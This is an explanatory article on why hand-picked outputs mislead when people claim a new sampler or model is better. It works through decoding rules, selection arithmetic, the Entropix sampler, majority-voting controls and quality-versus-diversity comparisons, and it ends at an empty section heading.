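# Judging claims that a generative model's output has improved: why demonstrations mislead and how to compare fairly

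## What a sampler changes and what one good output can show

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new text, images or other material. Language models, which produce text, rarely give the same answer twice to the same request, because software picks each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely. Anyone who runs that software can change how it picks words, or can reword the request (the prompt). Both are far cheaper than training a new model, and researchers, companies and hobbyists regularly announce that such a change has improved a model's output.

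The evidence in these announcements is often a few impressive outputs, perhaps beside a dull one from the older method. Genuine outputs can still give the claim very little support. How much support they give depends on how the change affects the model's probabilities and how the displayed outputs were chosen.

### From scores to a drawn token

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a raw score for every token on the list. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the loop repeats.

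Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole list. Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and the list has only five tokens: "hot", "cold", "good", "salty" and "purple". Let their scores be 2.81, 2.11, 1.67, 0.69 and −0.01. The exponentials are 16.61, 8.25, 5.31, 1.99 and 0.99, which add up to 33.15, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03.

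To draw a token, the software lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. "Hot" occupies 0 to 0.50, "cold" 0.50 to 0.75, "good" 0.75 to 0.91, "salty" 0.91 to 0.97, and "purple" the rest. A draw of 0.30 gives "hot", and 0.93 gives "salty". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces of unequal length.

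The numbers look random but come from a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed. If the model, text and settings stay the same, the output changes only when the seed does. Commercial services can be an exception, according to Hydari and Iqbal, because they may process requests in different batches or with slightly different arithmetic. This shifts the probabilities themselves, which a seed usually cannot prevent.

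### Five rules on one distribution

A sampler, or decoding method, is the rule that picks each next token from these probabilities. Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, treat it as a transformation of a frozen model's probabilities. Changing the sampler does not change what the model has learned.

Greedy decoding involves no draw at all: it always takes the most probable token, here "hot".

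Temperature sampling divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that offers that setting usually switches to greedy decoding.

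Truncation means discarding unlikely tokens before the draw and rescaling the rest. Three rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, "hot" and "cold" remain.
- Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "hot" and "cold" reach only 0.75, and adding "good" brings the total to 0.91, so three tokens remain.
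- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 the threshold is 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05, so "salty" stays and "purple" goes.

| Rule | hot | cold | good | salty | purple | Token at a draw of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (T = 1) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.060 | 0.030 | salty |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | hot |
| T = 0.5 | 0.730 | 0.182 | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.003 | good |
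| T = 2 | 0.349 | 0.247 | 0.198 | 0.121 | 0.086 | purple |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cold |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.549 | 0.275 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | good |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.258 | 0.165 | 0.062 | 0 | good |

The last column shows that the same random number can produce different tokens under different samplers. But at a draw of 0.30, every row gives "hot", so nobody could tell from that token which sampler produced it.

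Samplers may discard improbable tokens because the risk of drawing one recurs at every step. If each step carried the same 3% chance of a token as misplaced as "purple", a 200-token passage would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or 0.998. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which proposed top-p, attributed the incoherence of untruncated text to this "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together receive too much weight. When Holtzman and colleagues searched for highly probable text instead, GPT-2, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019, fell into loops, and they found that each repetition of a phrase made another more probable.

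Truncation rules differ in where they cut off the tail of unlikely tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used top-k with k = 10 to write stories, on the grounds that a very unlikely word can damage everything after it. Holtzman and colleagues objected to any fixed k, because a small k makes the text bland where dozens of continuations are reasonable, and a large k lets in unsuitable tokens where only one or two are. With top-p, the number of tokens kept varies with the distribution.

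In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) designed min-p for high temperatures, where top-p may again admit poor tokens. In one of their examples, a sentence about rainbows breaks off after "dispersion of", and the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 that falls to 34.4%, and top-p keeps "water" and "moisture" as candidates, whereas min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". The example explains the rule well, but judging whether min-p makes whole texts better requires many texts, and researchers dispute whether it does.

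The order in which temperature and min-p are applied also affects which tokens are kept. Nguyen and colleagues apply min-p after temperature and recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. In the soup example, at temperature 2, "hot" has a probability of 0.349, so a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.035, and "purple" is kept with 0.086. Applying min-p first would have removed "purple". In general, a fraction b applied after temperature T keeps the same tokens as a fraction of b to the power T applied before it, so 0.1 after temperature 2 is equivalent to 0.01 before it. Two people who report "min-p 0.1, temperature 2" may be running different samplers if their software applies the two steps in different orders.

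There is no standard sampler setting either. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, users typically find a temperature for each application by ad hoc experiment.

### "It can" and "it is better"

An impressive output may come with the claim that the model can produce such output, or with the different claim that a new method produces better output than an old one.

A single output may establish an existence claim. Mathematics provides clear examples because software can check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which a solution counted only if it passed the proof checker Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, with one attempt and a budget of $300 for each problem. Either proof shows that the model can solve an open problem of this difficulty.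 Calculating its 3% success rate also requires the results of the other 66 attempts.

Epoch AI also disclosed further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved one problem six times out of six and another once in three, while 172 attempts on other problems failed. A reader who saw only the finished proofs could not tell which problem the model solved more reliably.

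Even an existence claim depends on how the output was produced. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper behind the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom list what announcements of solved problems often leave unclear, including how much human experts guided the model and how much of the solution was already in the literature. For a striking poem or story, the equivalent questions are whether someone edited it and whether the model reproduced a text from its training data.

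Existence claims about samplers are also rather easy to satisfy. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and neither temperature nor truncation can add new tokens. Any text that a model produces under top-p or min-p could therefore have come from the same model without them, though perhaps only very rarely. A sampler changes how often different texts appear, so a claim that one sampler is better is a claim about frequencies.

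Such a claim compares two distributions of outputs. Suppose a reader judges each output as good or not good, and the old method gives good outputs at a rate a and the new one at a rate b. The claim is that b is greater than a. One good output from the new method proves that b is above zero, but it gives no information about a. It also gives no information about diversity, which is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. For example, a sampler that returned the same excellent paragraph for every story request would look superb in a demonstration of one output.

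Testing a comparative claim requires things that a demonstration lacks. The baseline is the existing method to which the new one is compared. Su and colleagues, for example, chose the single fixed setting that had scored best on validation problems, which is harder to beat than a default setting. A control is a comparison condition that differs from the new method only in the feature under test, such as the same temperature with a different truncation rule. A proxy metric is an automatic score that stands in for human judgement of quality, though a high score may reflect something else. Blinded judgement means rating outputs without knowing which method or author produced them.

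### The arithmetic of selected examples

Suppose a new sampler improves nothing, and 10% of outputs are excellent under both the old method and the new one. Its inventor generates 20 outputs and publishes the best. The probability that none of the 20 is excellent is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the probability of having at least one excellent output to publish is 0.88. The chance of having three or more is still about one in three. An inventor who looks through 20 outputs will therefore probably have an impressive example to show even if the sampler is no better than the old one.

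*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) gives the general formula. If a convincing result has probability γ when the claimed effect is absent, then the best of m independent tries will be convincing with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^m. This probability passes one half when m reaches roughly 0.69/γ, which is about seven tries when γ is 10%.

A side-by-side display is even more misleading if only one side has been selected. If the two methods are identical and the inventor prints the best of 20 new outputs next to a single old one, all 21 outputs come from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the best new output beats the old one with probability 20/21, or about 95%. This is true however quality varies, as long as there are no ties.

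Selection can occur across users even if none of them sifts through their own failures. Suppose 1,000 people try a new sampler once each, it gives an excellent output 5% of the time, and only the 50 people who get one post it. The old sampler gives an excellent output 10% of the time, but it is no longer news, so only 100 people try it that week and ten post. The new sampler gets five times as many posts despite being half as likely to give an excellent output, and every post is honest. If each of the 1,000 people trying the new sampler takes 20 draws instead of one, about 640 of them will get at least one excellent output.

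Reports of AI successes in mathematics have also left out failures. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted the mathematician Terence Tao on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of attempts on Erdős problems that showed a success rate of one to two percent at a time when individual successes were going viral. Newer models have since overtaken the ones discussed in both articles, but whatever the model, announced solutions alone don't show how many attempts were made. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator".

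The remedy is to state how many outputs one discarded, but few people do. NPR's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025) reports on a television advertisement that P.J. Accetturo made with Google's video generator Veo 3. Accetturo said it took 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips. That is a yield of roughly 4 to 5%, as judged by one experienced editor, and a viewer could hardly have guessed it from the finished advertisement. OpenAI also disclosed its selection when it announced GPT-2. A footnote to *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says that staff chose the samples by hand, "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking". The main text says that a good sample took a few tries and that about half the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI later released some 250,000 outputs for each combination of model and sampling settings, which allowed others to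 check.

Researchers who work on image models seem to discount the sample images they see in papers. The user study in *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) found a general assumption that authors cherry-pick the images they print, and noted that relatively few had released large unselected sets. But discounting every paper equally is a poor substitute for knowing how many outputs each author chose from, because it penalises an author who printed the first ten outputs as heavily as one who printed the best ten of a thousand.

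Authors can select prompts and settings as well as outputs. Greedy decoding returns a single output per prompt, so there are no outputs to choose among, but the author still decides which prompts to print. The forum post *Are PaLM outputs cherry-picked?* raises this doubt about the published examples for PaLM, a Google language model. The examples came from greedy decoding, but it was unclear how the researchers had picked the questions. An author can also try forty temperatures and report only the best.

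Whole models can be selected in the same way. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let certain companies test many variants privately and publish only the best result, and counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard.) If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only through measurement error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true value.

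### How much one success weighs

A single success that wasn't selected from several attempts is some evidence that a method has improved. The strength of that evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the success if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the old method succeeds 40% of the time, and the dispute is whether the new one succeeds 60% of the time or the same 40%. Someone promises to report the result of one run of the new method, and the run succeeds. The ratio is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5 to 1. A reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of an improvement at 60%, up from 50%. One success is therefore weak evidence even for a gain from 40% to 60%, which would be large by the standards of this field.

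The ratios from independent runs multiply. A failure has a ratio of 0.40/0.60, which cancels one success, so in this example only the surplus of successes over failures counts. Six successes in ten runs leave a surplus of two and a ratio of 2.25 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes a surplus of eight, which a method that succeeds 60% of the time needs about 40 runs on average to produce. This gives a rough idea of the sample sizes a fair test requires.

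Undisclosed selection removes most of the little evidence that one good output provides. In the earlier example, the old method produces excellent outputs 10% of the time. Suppose the claim is that the new method doubles this rate to 20%. A single unselected excellent output would favour the claim by 2 to 1. But the best of 20 outputs will be excellent with probability 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.88 if it is false, so an excellent output selected this way favours the claim by only 1.13 to 1.

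Knowing how many outputs were discarded can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose the inventor publishes two excellent outputs. If those were the only two generated, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of the doubled rate (20% excellent rather than 10%). If there were 18 others and none was excellent, the ratio is 0.20² × 0.80¹⁸ divided by 0.10² × 0.90¹⁸, or 0.48. That is about 2 to 1 against the doubled rate, even though the published outputs are the same.

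Showing more outputs adds less evidence than one might expect. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that the ratios multiply only when the results are independent, and outputs that share a model and a shortcut tend to succeed together. Ten good sonnets from one prompt are therefore closer to one observation of that prompt than to ten observations of a sampler.

What counts as a success matters at least as much as the number of successes. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with programs that reconstruct the picture a person was looking at from a recording of their brain activity. Modern image generators produce realistic pictures whether or not the recording contributes anything. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do, the ratio between the two rates is only 1.06 to 1. A stricter test is whether someone can use the reconstruction to pick the true picture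 out of 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, a ratio of 90 to 1. These figures are illustrative, but the same difficulty applies to samplers. A current language model produces fluent, striking prose under most reasonable settings, so getting such prose under a new setting is very weak evidence that the new setting helped.

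## Entropix: a sampler praised before it was tested

In October 2024 a new sampler, Entropix, gained a following among people who run language models on their own computers. Its developer, who goes by xjdr, had posted an output from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The output correctly gave 9.9 as larger than 9.11, a comparison that many larger models got wrong. xjdr had changed only the rule that picks the model's tokens, without retraining it.

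The blogger Tim Kellogg reproduced the output in *What is entropix doing?* on 10 October. The model added 0.1 to each number, got 10 and 9.21, and concluded that 9.9 was larger because 10 is greater than 9.21. This method is strange but valid. Kellogg suggested that software version numbers had misled other models, since version 9.11 does come after 9.9.

A month earlier OpenAI had released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and hobbyists wanted similar behaviour from free models. xjdr stated this aim on *entropix*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI News' newsletter *not much happened this weekend* (2024) described Entropix as possibly the most promising of the open attempts. Durner noted in *Entropy-based "Shrek Sampling"* that volunteers were adapting the code to other hardware and models within days of its release.

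### How Entropix chooses an action

Entropix treats the spread of the model's probabilities as a sign of how sure the model is, and changes its behaviour accordingly. It measures the spread in two ways. Both start from the surprise of a token, −log₂ p(i), which is 1 bit for a token with probability 0.5 and 2 bits for one with 0.25. Entropy is the average surprise, and varentropy is the variance of the surprise around that average:

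H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

V = Σ p(i) (−log₂ p(i) − H)²

In the soup example, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.03, so the surprises are 1, 2, 2.64, 4.06 and 5.06 bits. The entropy is 1.82 and the varentropy is 1.07. Suppose instead that one token has a 90% probability and a thousand others share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy is a little lower, at 1.47, but the varentropy is 15.5, because each draw is either barely surprising or very surprising. According to *Analysis and applications of the residual varentropy of random lifetimes* (2020), varentropy indicates how meaningful the entropy is, because single observations tend to lie close to the average when varentropy is small.

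High and low values of the two measures give four quadrants, each with its own action. M Sea Bass, in *Entropix*, quotes the code for each:

- If both are low, the code takes the most probable token.
- If entropy is high and varentropy low, many tokens are about equally likely. The code inserts a token meant to make the model pause and reason. If it has just done so, it draws at a raised temperature instead.
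- If entropy is low and varentropy high, the action is "branch". Kellogg understood this as following several continuations and keeping the best. The code raised the temperature and drew a single token.
- If both are high, the action is "resample", which Kellogg described as starting over. The code drew one token at a temperature of at least 2, with a tighter top-p limit.

The table applies the quoted thresholds to some invented distributions. The actions would be the same with natural logarithms in place of base 2.

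| Distribution | Entropy | Varentropy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 99.9%, one at 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.10 (just under the limit) | Take the top token |
| 32 equally likely tokens | 5.00 | 0 | Insert a thinking token |
| One at 90%, 1,000 sharing 10% | 1.47 | 15.5 | "Branch" |
| One at 50%, 10,000 sharing 50% | 7.64 | 44.1 | "Resample" |
| The five soup tokens | 1.82 | 1.07 | None of the four |

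The soup example falls outside all four quadrants. So does a distribution that gives one token 99% and a single rival the rest, because its varentropy of 0.44 exceeds the limit of 0.1. In such cases the code fell back on drawing five candidates and keeping the one that scored best on a formula combining entropy, varentropy and the model's internal attention weights. The algorithm people discussed could therefore differ a good deal from the code they ran, so anyone testing Entropix had to say which of the two they meant.

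### The claims and the missing figures

On the project page, xjdr wrote that "the initial eval results look incredible" but did not report any. xjdr did warn on the same page, in capital letters, that the project was unfinished and unstable.

Other people made or repeated the stronger claims. In *Why is entropix important?*, Kellogg shared a circulating chart that he said showed gains over "some unspecified baseline". He added that he had seen no authoritative claims and that there was no paper. The AI News issue contained several machine-written summaries of online discussion. One attributed the claims of fewer hallucinations (invented facts) and better narrative consistency to xjdr's social media posts. Another stated that Entropix "demonstrates" these improvements, so its readers could not tell that the evidence was the developer's word.

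In a November *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2024) recommended Entropix with a coding model from the Qwen family. He based this on graphs of entropy against varentropy, in which Qwen's points formed clearer curves than Llama's. Such graphs describe a model's uncertainty but don't show whether the resulting programs run. Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the AI company Pleias, had tried the sampler on an even smaller model and liked the direction, but told Durner that it "definitely needs more testing".

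Two years later, searches turn up no benchmark scores for Entropix itself, either from xjdr or from independent testers. The public record therefore doesn't show whether it worked or whether it made some models worse.

### What one correct answer left open

The most obvious missing figure is how often Llama 3.2 1B answers correctly under ordinary sampling. Searches turn up no measured rate for this model on whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. The question has only two plausible answers, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Against that rate, one correct answer would favour even a perfect sampler by only 2 to 1, and by less if xjdr had picked it from several attempts or questions. Asking the same model the same question a hundred times with the old sampler would have estimated the missing rate. Kellogg instead compared it with models 10 or 100 times its size, which shows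 that the result was unusual but gives little evidence of how much the sampler contributed.

Wang and Zhou, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that a model may start to reason step by step if the software takes a runner-up token instead of the most probable one. This makes the claim for Entropix more plausible, but it also means that ordinary random sampling, which often picks runner-up tokens, should sometimes produce the same reasoning.

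A fair test would also have needed a mix of pairs, some where the number with more digits is larger and some where it is smaller. In this pair it is smaller, so a sampler that merely pushed the model towards shorter numbers would get it right, but would fail on 9.1 against 9.11.

Entropix can also use extra computation. A thinking token lengthens the answer, and real branching would generate several continuations and discard most of them. Extra computation often raises accuracy whatever triggers it, so Entropix should be compared with a simple method that uses the same amount.

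### Majority voting as the control

The standard simple method for questions with a definite answer is majority voting, or self-consistency. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) describes it as sampling several independent chains of reasoning, extracting the answer from each and returning the most frequent one.

Suppose a model gets a question with two possible answers right 60% of the time. The majority of three answers will be right 65% of the time, and the majority of nine, 73%. If a new sampler uses as much computation as nine ordinary answers and scores 70%, it beats a single answer by ten points but does worse than a majority vote using the same computation. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of nine answers lowers accuracy to 27%.

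This control proved important in research on multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that debate among three copies clearly beat a single answer and slightly beat a vote of three. But the three copies produced more than three answers, because each answered again in every round. Debate did significantly worse than a vote with as many answers as the whole debate. The paper attributed the gain to agreement among many answers, so the gain need not mean that the models had corrected their mistakes.

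Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributed most of the gains from debate to voting. For one seven-billion-parameter model, voting alone raised average accuracy on seven tests from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average, because many wins and losses cancelled out. It also noted that the earlier debate studies it reviewed had not compared methods using equal amounts of computation.

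The broadest recent test is *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covered 23 small models. Three debaters over three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 6.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Their advantage over a vote of nine independent answers was indistinguishable from zero on both tests. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% at one round to 87.2% at two, then stayed flat through five.

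Self-correction has meanwhile regained some credibility, at least relative to debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate between copies of a model with having each copy revise its answer in isolation. On a hard selection of MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 66.7% with isolated revision and 60.7% with debate. Both beat a single answer, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have made it look successful.

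Comparing Entropix with a vote among ordinary answers, using the same total number of tokens, would have shown whether it made good use of the extra computation. Testing whether entropy was the right trigger takes a second control, which performs the same actions equally often but at random moments. If thinking tokens inserted at random helped just as much, the measurements of entropy and varentropy would add nothing. This second control also works for stories and poems, which have no final answers to count.

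### The case for tinkering first

Kellogg argued that Entropix was better off skipping the usual order, in which a crowd gathers only after researchers have published replicable results. Ten people had already contributed code, and about sixteen more contributions were waiting. Someone had written a separate implementation and reported corroborating results, and others were trying variants. He called this "a fully open scientific process" and preferred it to a paper. He also pointed out that a sampling trick which helps only when a model is stuck would do badly if applied everywhere, so it might never pass an ordinary benchmark on its own.

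The last point is a good one, but it concerns the individual tricks, and a system that chooses well among them should still score higher overall. Early tinkering can also find ideas that a formal study would miss, and anyone could inspect the code. But none of this explains the lack of test results, because small models take little time or hardware to test. The developer of a later sampler inspired by Entropix, described in the forum post *cybernetic entropy control*, ran a two-billion-parameter model on 200 mathematics problems in about an hour on a home graphics card. Kellogg also advised readers not to take the benchmarks too seriously when they arrived, since the method could go much further, but that reasoning could be used to dismiss a bad result as easily as a modest one.

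### Entropy-guided samplers with published scores

The premise that entropy is related to difficulty has held up reasonably well. *EAGer* (2025) drew 32 answers per problem from the model Qwen3 4B and compared the highest entropies in each answer with the share of answers that were correct. The correlation was about −0.55, so the model tended to fail more often on problems where it was more uncertain. A sampler could use entropy to decide where to apply more computation.

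Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Next Token Prediction*, built something close to the branching that people had expected of Entropix. When entropy is high, their software draws several continuations up to the next punctuation mark and keeps the one the model rates as most probable per token. The higher the entropy, the more continuations it draws. They prove that this beats a single draw, but the proof assumes that a correct continuation, once drawn, always gets the best rating, and that assumption is what needs testing.

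They published token counts beside the scores, so readers can compare each score with the number of tokens used to get it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the tokens generated in brackets. MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems, and they used 200 of them. StrategyQA tests common-sense reasoning. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and returns the most probable one.

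| Method | GSM8K | MATH | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 79.4% (150) | 41.5% (290) | 72.0% (60) |
| Cautious sampling | 81.6% (460) | 47.1% (870) | 73.2% (350) |
| Beam search, width 5 | 82.3% (740) | 48.0% (1,460) | 72.9% (310) |
| Vote of 40 answers | 84.8% (6,030) | 56.0% (11,700) | 76.2% (2,450) |
| Vote of 40 cautious answers | 85.2% (18,400) | 57.5% (34,500) | 76.3% (13,900) |

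Cautious sampling uses three to six times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, so the most informative comparison would be with a vote of three to six ordinary answers, which the table doesn't include. Token use is also unequal in the bottom two rows, where cautious answers improve the vote by at most 1.5 points but use about three to six times as many tokens.

Voting didn't always score higher than cautious sampling. Wang and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% on MATH with cautious sampling and 29.5% with a vote of 40 ordinary answers, though the vote used more than ten times as many tokens. On GSM8K, the same model scored 65.7% with cautious sampling and 78.3% with the vote.

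*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to testing entropy as a trigger. It starts from a method that writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites from there, and accepts or rejects the rewrite by a rule that favours text with a high probability under the model. The new version picks points just before high-entropy tokens and skips passages where entropy stayed low. It had the best or joint best accuracy in five of the nine pairings of three models with three benchmarks, and it ran up to 12.6 times faster than the random version. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved 75.8% of the problems in MATH500. The speed result is more convincing than the accuracy result, because the accuracies of the competing methods came from other papers. The new version also considers five rewrites at a time, so the comparison with the random version does not isolate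 the effect of entropy.

Papers on other entropy methods have reported gains. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adjusts the model's scores at each step to lower the entropy, and claims three times the efficiency of majority voting. The method works best where the model's confidence tracks correctness. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs* (2026) instead tries to match the entropy of real language, and reports beating top-k, top-p and min-p on creative writing, GSM8K and summarisation. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) gives a proof that branching more at high entropy improves on a fixed amount of branching, under assumptions it calls mild.

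Amateur tests have gone less well. In a post on *cybernetic entropy control*, the developer announced a 3% improvement from a controller that continuously adjusts temperature and min-p to hold entropy near a target. The ordinary sampler solved 120 of the 200 problems. The nine versions of the controller solved between 100 and 127, and seven of them did worse than the ordinary sampler. The announced gain came from the best version, while the average for all nine was 56%, against 60% without a controller. The post included every result, so readers could work this out.

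The personal blog post *Forks and Locks* describes a sampler that raised the temperature where a coding model was uncertain and lowered it where the model was confident. On 175 programming problems with ten attempts each, it produced six fewer correct programs than a fixed setting. The blogger explains that entropy measures how uncertain the model is but doesn't identify the right option, so a higher temperature makes both good and bad alternatives more likely. On one hard problem, correct attempts rose from five to eight, which would have looked like an improvement if shown alone, but on an easier problem they fell from four to one. A net loss of six in 1,750 attempts is too small to show that the adaptive rule is worse in general, but it gives no sign of the improvement the blogger had expected.

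## Language GANs and diffusion language models: quality scored without diversity

Diversity matters a good deal in open-ended text such as news or stories, though it matters little for a mathematics problem with one right answer. A method can raise its quality score on open-ended text just by giving up diversity, as any existing sampler can by lowering its temperature. Researchers have mistaken such gains for progress in at least two lines of work, language GANs and diffusion language models.

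### Language GANs against a lower temperature

Ordinary language models learn by maximum likelihood, which means training raises the probability they give to each token that comes next in human text. During training the model predicts from human text, but when it generates, it predicts from its own output, including its mistakes. Many researchers blamed this mismatch, known as exposure bias, for poor output and tried generative adversarial networks (GANs) instead of maximum likelihood. In a language GAN, one network generates text and a second learns to distinguish it from human text. The first is trained to produce text that the second classifies as human.

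Several papers then reported that GANs produced better text than ordinary models. A common test used an artificial language in which a small network with random parameters, called the oracle, set the true probability of every sequence. Researchers trained each generator on the oracle's output, then scored the generator's own output by its average negative log-probability under the oracle, so lower was better. The ordinary model scored 9.40, and four adversarial models scored between 6.91 and 8.74.

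In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) lowered the ordinary model's temperature. Its score improved from 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 to 4.58 at 0.001, well ahead of every GAN. But at 0.001 the model produces practically the same sequence each time. The test didn't penalise that, so the GANs' earlier lead could also have come from a loss of diversity.

Even with a diversity score, it may be unclear which model is better, because one can score higher on quality and another on diversity. For real news text, researchers measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in human text. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which compares each generated sentence with the others, so a high value means repetition. On sequences of up to five words, LeakGAN had a BLEU of 0.27 and a Self-BLEU of 0.51, while SeqGAN had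 0.09 and 0.27. LeakGAN therefore scored better on quality and SeqGAN on diversity. An ordinary model at temperature 0.8 had 0.32 and 0.41, which beats LeakGAN on both scores but is still less varied than SeqGAN.

Caccia and colleagues therefore ran a temperature sweep, generating text from each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity as a curve. A model with higher quality at every level of diversity is the better choice whatever balance of the two a user wants, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on that balance. The sweep also shows whether a new method does anything that changing the temperature would not.

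Caccia and colleagues also gave the GANs the larger tuning budget. Testing every published variant was impractical, so they built one GAN with the features of several and tried 300 configurations of it on each dataset, compared with 50 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model still beat the GANs across the whole range, on both the artificial language and news text. Cooperative training, a related method, matched it only on the artificial language. When they tracked a GAN during training, its entropy dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial phase began. This fits the suspicion that GANs had mostly moved towards less diverse text, where quality scores are higher anyway.

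BLEU was a weak proxy for quality. When the temperature was set so that the ordinary model's BLEU score matched that of human text, its sentences still made little sense. Consistently good samples required a temperature so low that the model's five-word BLEU score was twice that of human text. The result also applied only to the GANs of that time. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) reports a GAN that came much closer to the ordinary model under the same kind of sweep. It was slightly ahead on one combined measure of quality and diversity, though by another measure the ordinary model's samples appeared more diverse.

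### Human ratings at equal diversity

Researchers can compare samplers in the same way as models. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) did this in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, with human ratings instead of BLEU. They used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and 48 prompts, each the first 20 words of a text. For each sampler they chose five settings, from nearly greedy to nearly unrestricted, and drew ten 30-token continuations per prompt and setting. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test rated five continuations of the same prompt at a time, producing over 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 samples.

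They measured diversity by estimating the entropy of each sampler's output, then compared ratings at equal entropy. Across a wide range of entropies, the samplers were rated about equally. They differed only at low entropy, where top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. Sampling from the unmodified probabilities gave the most diverse text and the lowest ratings. Someone who compared a strict top-p setting with unmodified sampling would therefore find a large improvement, but most of it would come from the lower diversity, and top-k or temperature could achieve that much too.

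Raters often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average ranking was more consistent. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same 150 tasks to two groups of workers, one at midnight and one at noon, both groups preferred top-p to top-k and temperature, and both ranked unmodified sampling far behind. The published version, Zhang and colleagues (2021), also reports that entropy correlated at about 0.8 with simpler counts of distinct words and word pairs. But continuations of 30 tokens are weak evidence of how samplers compare over several pages.

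In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) drew 25 answers per mathematics problem from Llama-3.1-8B and plotted accuracy against the variety of wording among the correct answers. Top-k, top-p, min-p and two other samplers mostly followed the same curve, and none was clearly best. Their own method rose above the curve for min-p, mainly at higher temperatures. It uses a small trained classifier to identify positions where a random draw is likely to spoil the answer, and takes the most probable token there. A sampler can therefore improve the trade-off between accuracy and variety, but this one needed information beyond the token probabilities.

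### The likelihood trap

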